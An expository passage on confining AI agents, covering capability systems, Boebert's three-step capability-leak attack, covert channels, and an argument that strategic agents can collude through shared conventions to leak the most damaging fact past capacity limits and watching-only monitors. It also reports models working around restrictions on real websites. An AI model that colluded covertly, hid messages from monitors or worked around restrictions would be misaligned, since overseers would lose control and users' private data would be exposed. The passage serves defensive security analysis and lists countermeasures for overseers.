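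As Miller and Shapiro put it, access to data depends on knowledge, not permission. For example, some links for sharing online documents are text strings, so anyone who has one can publish it to the world (exchange between Kemp and Landau, 2025, in *Capabilities in production systems*).

Keys that expire quickly make slow channels less useful. If the database service replaces a 128-bit key every minute, a channel of one bit per second can leak at most 60 bits of it before it expires, which leaves 2^68 possibilities. Checking who presents a token also helps, as in DelegateGuard.

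The safest arrangement is for the operating system's kernel to hold the capability itself. On Unix, for example, a program refers to an open file by a small number, such as 3. Another program that learns this number gains no access, because the kernel looks up "3" in each program's own list of open files. A harness can do the same with a ledger like L3M's, so that an agent that learns the name of a right through a covert channel doesn't gain the right.

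The holder of a right can still use it for someone else. The coder could read a customer's record and send the contents to the tester through the covert channel. At one bit per second, sending a megabyte of records would take 93 days, so limiting the channel's capacity does help here.

It does not help when the tester wants an action instead of a document. If the deployment agent releases the latest build whenever it notices a particular signal from the tester, a single bit is enough to get code released to customers. The deployment agent resembles a confused deputy, except that it may be cooperating knowingly. To limit the damage, the company has to restrict the deployment agent's right to release builds, for example to those that a human has approved.

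### The dispute over capability systems

A long dispute about capability systems centered on whether a channel for data can also carry rights. In 1984, Boebert argued that an unmodified capability system could not enforce the *-property ("star property"), a basic military security rule that forbids a program that may read secret data from writing to less secret places. A companion rule forbids programs from reading anything above their own security level.

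Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, reconstruct Boebert's argument. In terms of the running example, suppose the coder works with confidential data and the tester works only with public data. Both may read a public folder, but only the tester may write to it. The attack has three steps:

1. The tester puts its own capability to write to the public folder inside that folder.
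2. The coder reads the folder and obtains the capability.
3. The coder uses it to copy confidential data into the public folder.

Miller and colleagues agree that this system fails, but they reject Boebert's general conclusion. The attack works only if a program can send capabilities wherever it can send data. Most capability systems treat these as separate operations, so a designer can block the second step by letting the coder read data from the public folder but not take capabilities from it.

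Boebert's critics concede that he is right about any system that can't distinguish capabilities from data, including systems whose capabilities are strings of bits, unless the designers add further protection. His argument therefore applies to agents that keep passwords in their contexts, but not to agents whose rights exist only in the harness's ledger.

Miller and colleagues also dispute critics' claim that anyone who can use a capability can give it away, so that capabilities spread without limit. They reply that in most real capability systems, the giver must also hold a capability for the recipient. Two groups of programs with no connection between them can therefore never become connected, and a designer can check this from the starting graph, much as with islands in the take-grant model.

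Miller and Shapiro describe how a customer can create an isolated program. The manufacturer supplies only code, packaged in a "factory" that the customer can trust to contain no capabilities. The customer starts the program and chooses every capability it receives. This would not work for a program that was already running, because it might have connections the customer didn't know about. By the same reasoning, a company can confine a vendor's agent more easily if the company's own harness starts the agent than if the agent already runs on the vendor's machines.

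Jerry Leichter, quoted in a mailing-list message by Frantz (2015), objected to the comparison with access lists in *Capability Myths Demolished*. He complained that the paper extended the capability model to answer its critics, but did not consider that supporters of access lists might extend theirs too. The objection is relevant to which kind of system is better, but it does not undermine the claim that capability systems can confine programs.

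That claim is also narrower than Lampson's original problem. Miller and Shapiro say they address only intended ways of communicating and leave out covert channels, as does the seL4 information-flow proof.

### One damaging fact

Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, argues that limiting how much information leaks may not limit the harm. The paper returns to Lampson's service and its owner, but makes both agents that can reason about each other. The customer can tell whether a bill is plausible, but not whether it is exactly right.

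Suppose the service handles a loan applicant's one-megabyte file, and the customer knows that each bill can carry at most one bit. After ten bills, the owner has learned at most ten bits, or about a millionth of the file. This classical guarantee still holds, but if the service can choose which bits to send, it can use the first one to reveal whether the applicant is likely to default.

The service and the owner may not need to agree beforehand on which question the bit answers. Each can work out which fact would matter most and expect the other to reach the same conclusion. Game theorists call such an obvious shared choice a Schelling point. The channel then has to carry only the answer.

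Schroeder de Witt accepts that this is data compression with a shared codebook, which information theory already allows for, but says the concern is that the agents choose what to keep according to how much damage it can do. Security researchers had already measured leaks by their value to an attacker, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, and Moskowitz and Kang had warned about short messages in 1994. The new argument is mainly about what designers can conclude from a limit on capacity when the agents can choose which fact to leak.

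According to Schroeder de Witt, a designer can still infer a limit on harm from a limit on information if at least one of three conditions holds:

- The sender is not strategic, so it does not select the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a damaging fact.
- The channel's remaining capacity is less than the entropy of the most damaging fact, meaning the uncertainty about it in bits.

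The first condition must cover the program's author as well as the program. Schroeder de Witt says that an ordinary program has no reason to prefer a credit score to a random fragment of the file, but the owner of Lampson's service could have written the service to leak exactly that score. Agents make the problem worse because they can choose to leak a fact that their developer never thought of, and because nobody can read that choice in their code.

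The second condition is hard to establish for language models because they learn from much of the same text. Schroeder de Witt cites studies in which models often settled on the same conventions without being told which to use. Two copies of one model presumably have even more in common.

The third condition is easiest to meet when the harm depends on a large amount of data. If an attacker needs the whole megabyte, a limit of ten bits is ample protection. But a yes-or-no fact has an entropy of at most one bit, and less if one answer is much more likely. For a disease that affects 1% of people, the entropy of a diagnosis is only about 0.08 bits.

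Even a capacity below the entropy may not be low enough. Suppose a fact is equally likely to be true or false, and the channel delivers the answer with an 11% chance of error. The channel carries only about half a bit, yet the receiver can now guess correctly 89% of the time instead of 50%. Elsewhere in the paper, Schroeder de Witt gives a safer standard, that the channel must carry almost no information about the damaging fact. This limit must also apply to the total carried for as long as the fact matters. A channel that carries one bit an hour would be acceptable under the Orange Book, but it could reveal a diagnosis within a few hours.

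### Does greater skill favour the agents?

As models improve, so do both the agents and the systems that monitor them. Schroeder de Witt argues that this favours the agents. A better monitor can find more channels and reduce their capacity, but limiting capacity may not limit harm. Better agents can hide messages more effectively and choose more damaging facts to send. Developers can't leave these skills out without making the agents less useful.

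There is some evidence that agents have the necessary skills. Preliminary experiments in 2026 suggested that capable agents can communicate covertly. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites, mostly by working around a restriction instead of stopping. But neither finding shows whether agents improve faster than monitors, so the claim that agents gain more rests mainly on theory.

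The theoretical argument depends on three assumptions about the overseer, who may be able to change each of them:

| Assumption | How an overseer could change it |
|---|---|
| The customer cannot check the exact bill | Have ordinary code calculate the bill from records the agent cannot alter |
| Monitors only watch the messages | Have the harness rewrite messages or replace them with a few fixed options |
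| An outside observer cannot repeat the agents' training | Have the developer, who controls the training, compare several training runs |

Changing the first assumption can remove a channel completely. If the bill depends only on the number of records the customer submitted, the agent cannot influence it, however skilful the agent is. This is Lampson's masking rule. The rule does not work for a summary or a computer program, because the company is paying the agent to decide what to write.

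The second assumption matters because the cryptographic results that Schroeder de Witt cites are about monitors that only watch. They show that, under suitable conditions, some hidden messages are practically undetectable to such monitors. None of the schemes provides a general guarantee that its messages would survive a monitor's deliberate changes. But rewriting text doesn't necessarily remove information in its meaning, and it can make the text less useful. Replacing a report with "pass" or "fail" removes far more, though the agent's choice between them still carries up to one bit. If ordinary code runs the tests and reports the result, the agent loses that choice, but it may still influence the result through the code it wrote.

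Changing the third assumption would help less. Repeating the training might show that agents can develop many different conventions, but not which one a particular pair is using. A more direct test is to run the same agents several times with different secrets and compare their outputs. This resembles Millen's test for non-interference and takes advantage of the overseer's control over what the agents see. Like any test of behaviour, it can't prove that nothing leaks.

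Overseers can sometimes look for hidden communication between agents by posing as one agent and seeing whether another responds. Schroeder de Witt points out that this test stops working if agents can verify each other's identity. But identity checks protect agents from impostors, so removing them would create a different security problem.

The claim about skill is therefore most convincing when agents must handle damaging secrets, write freely and communicate with people or agents outside the company's control. An overseer can avoid much of the contest by withholding the secret, as with the scheduling agent that saw only free and busy times. But an agent that approves or rejects loans needs each applicant's credit score, and its decision reveals something about that score even if every covert channel is closed.
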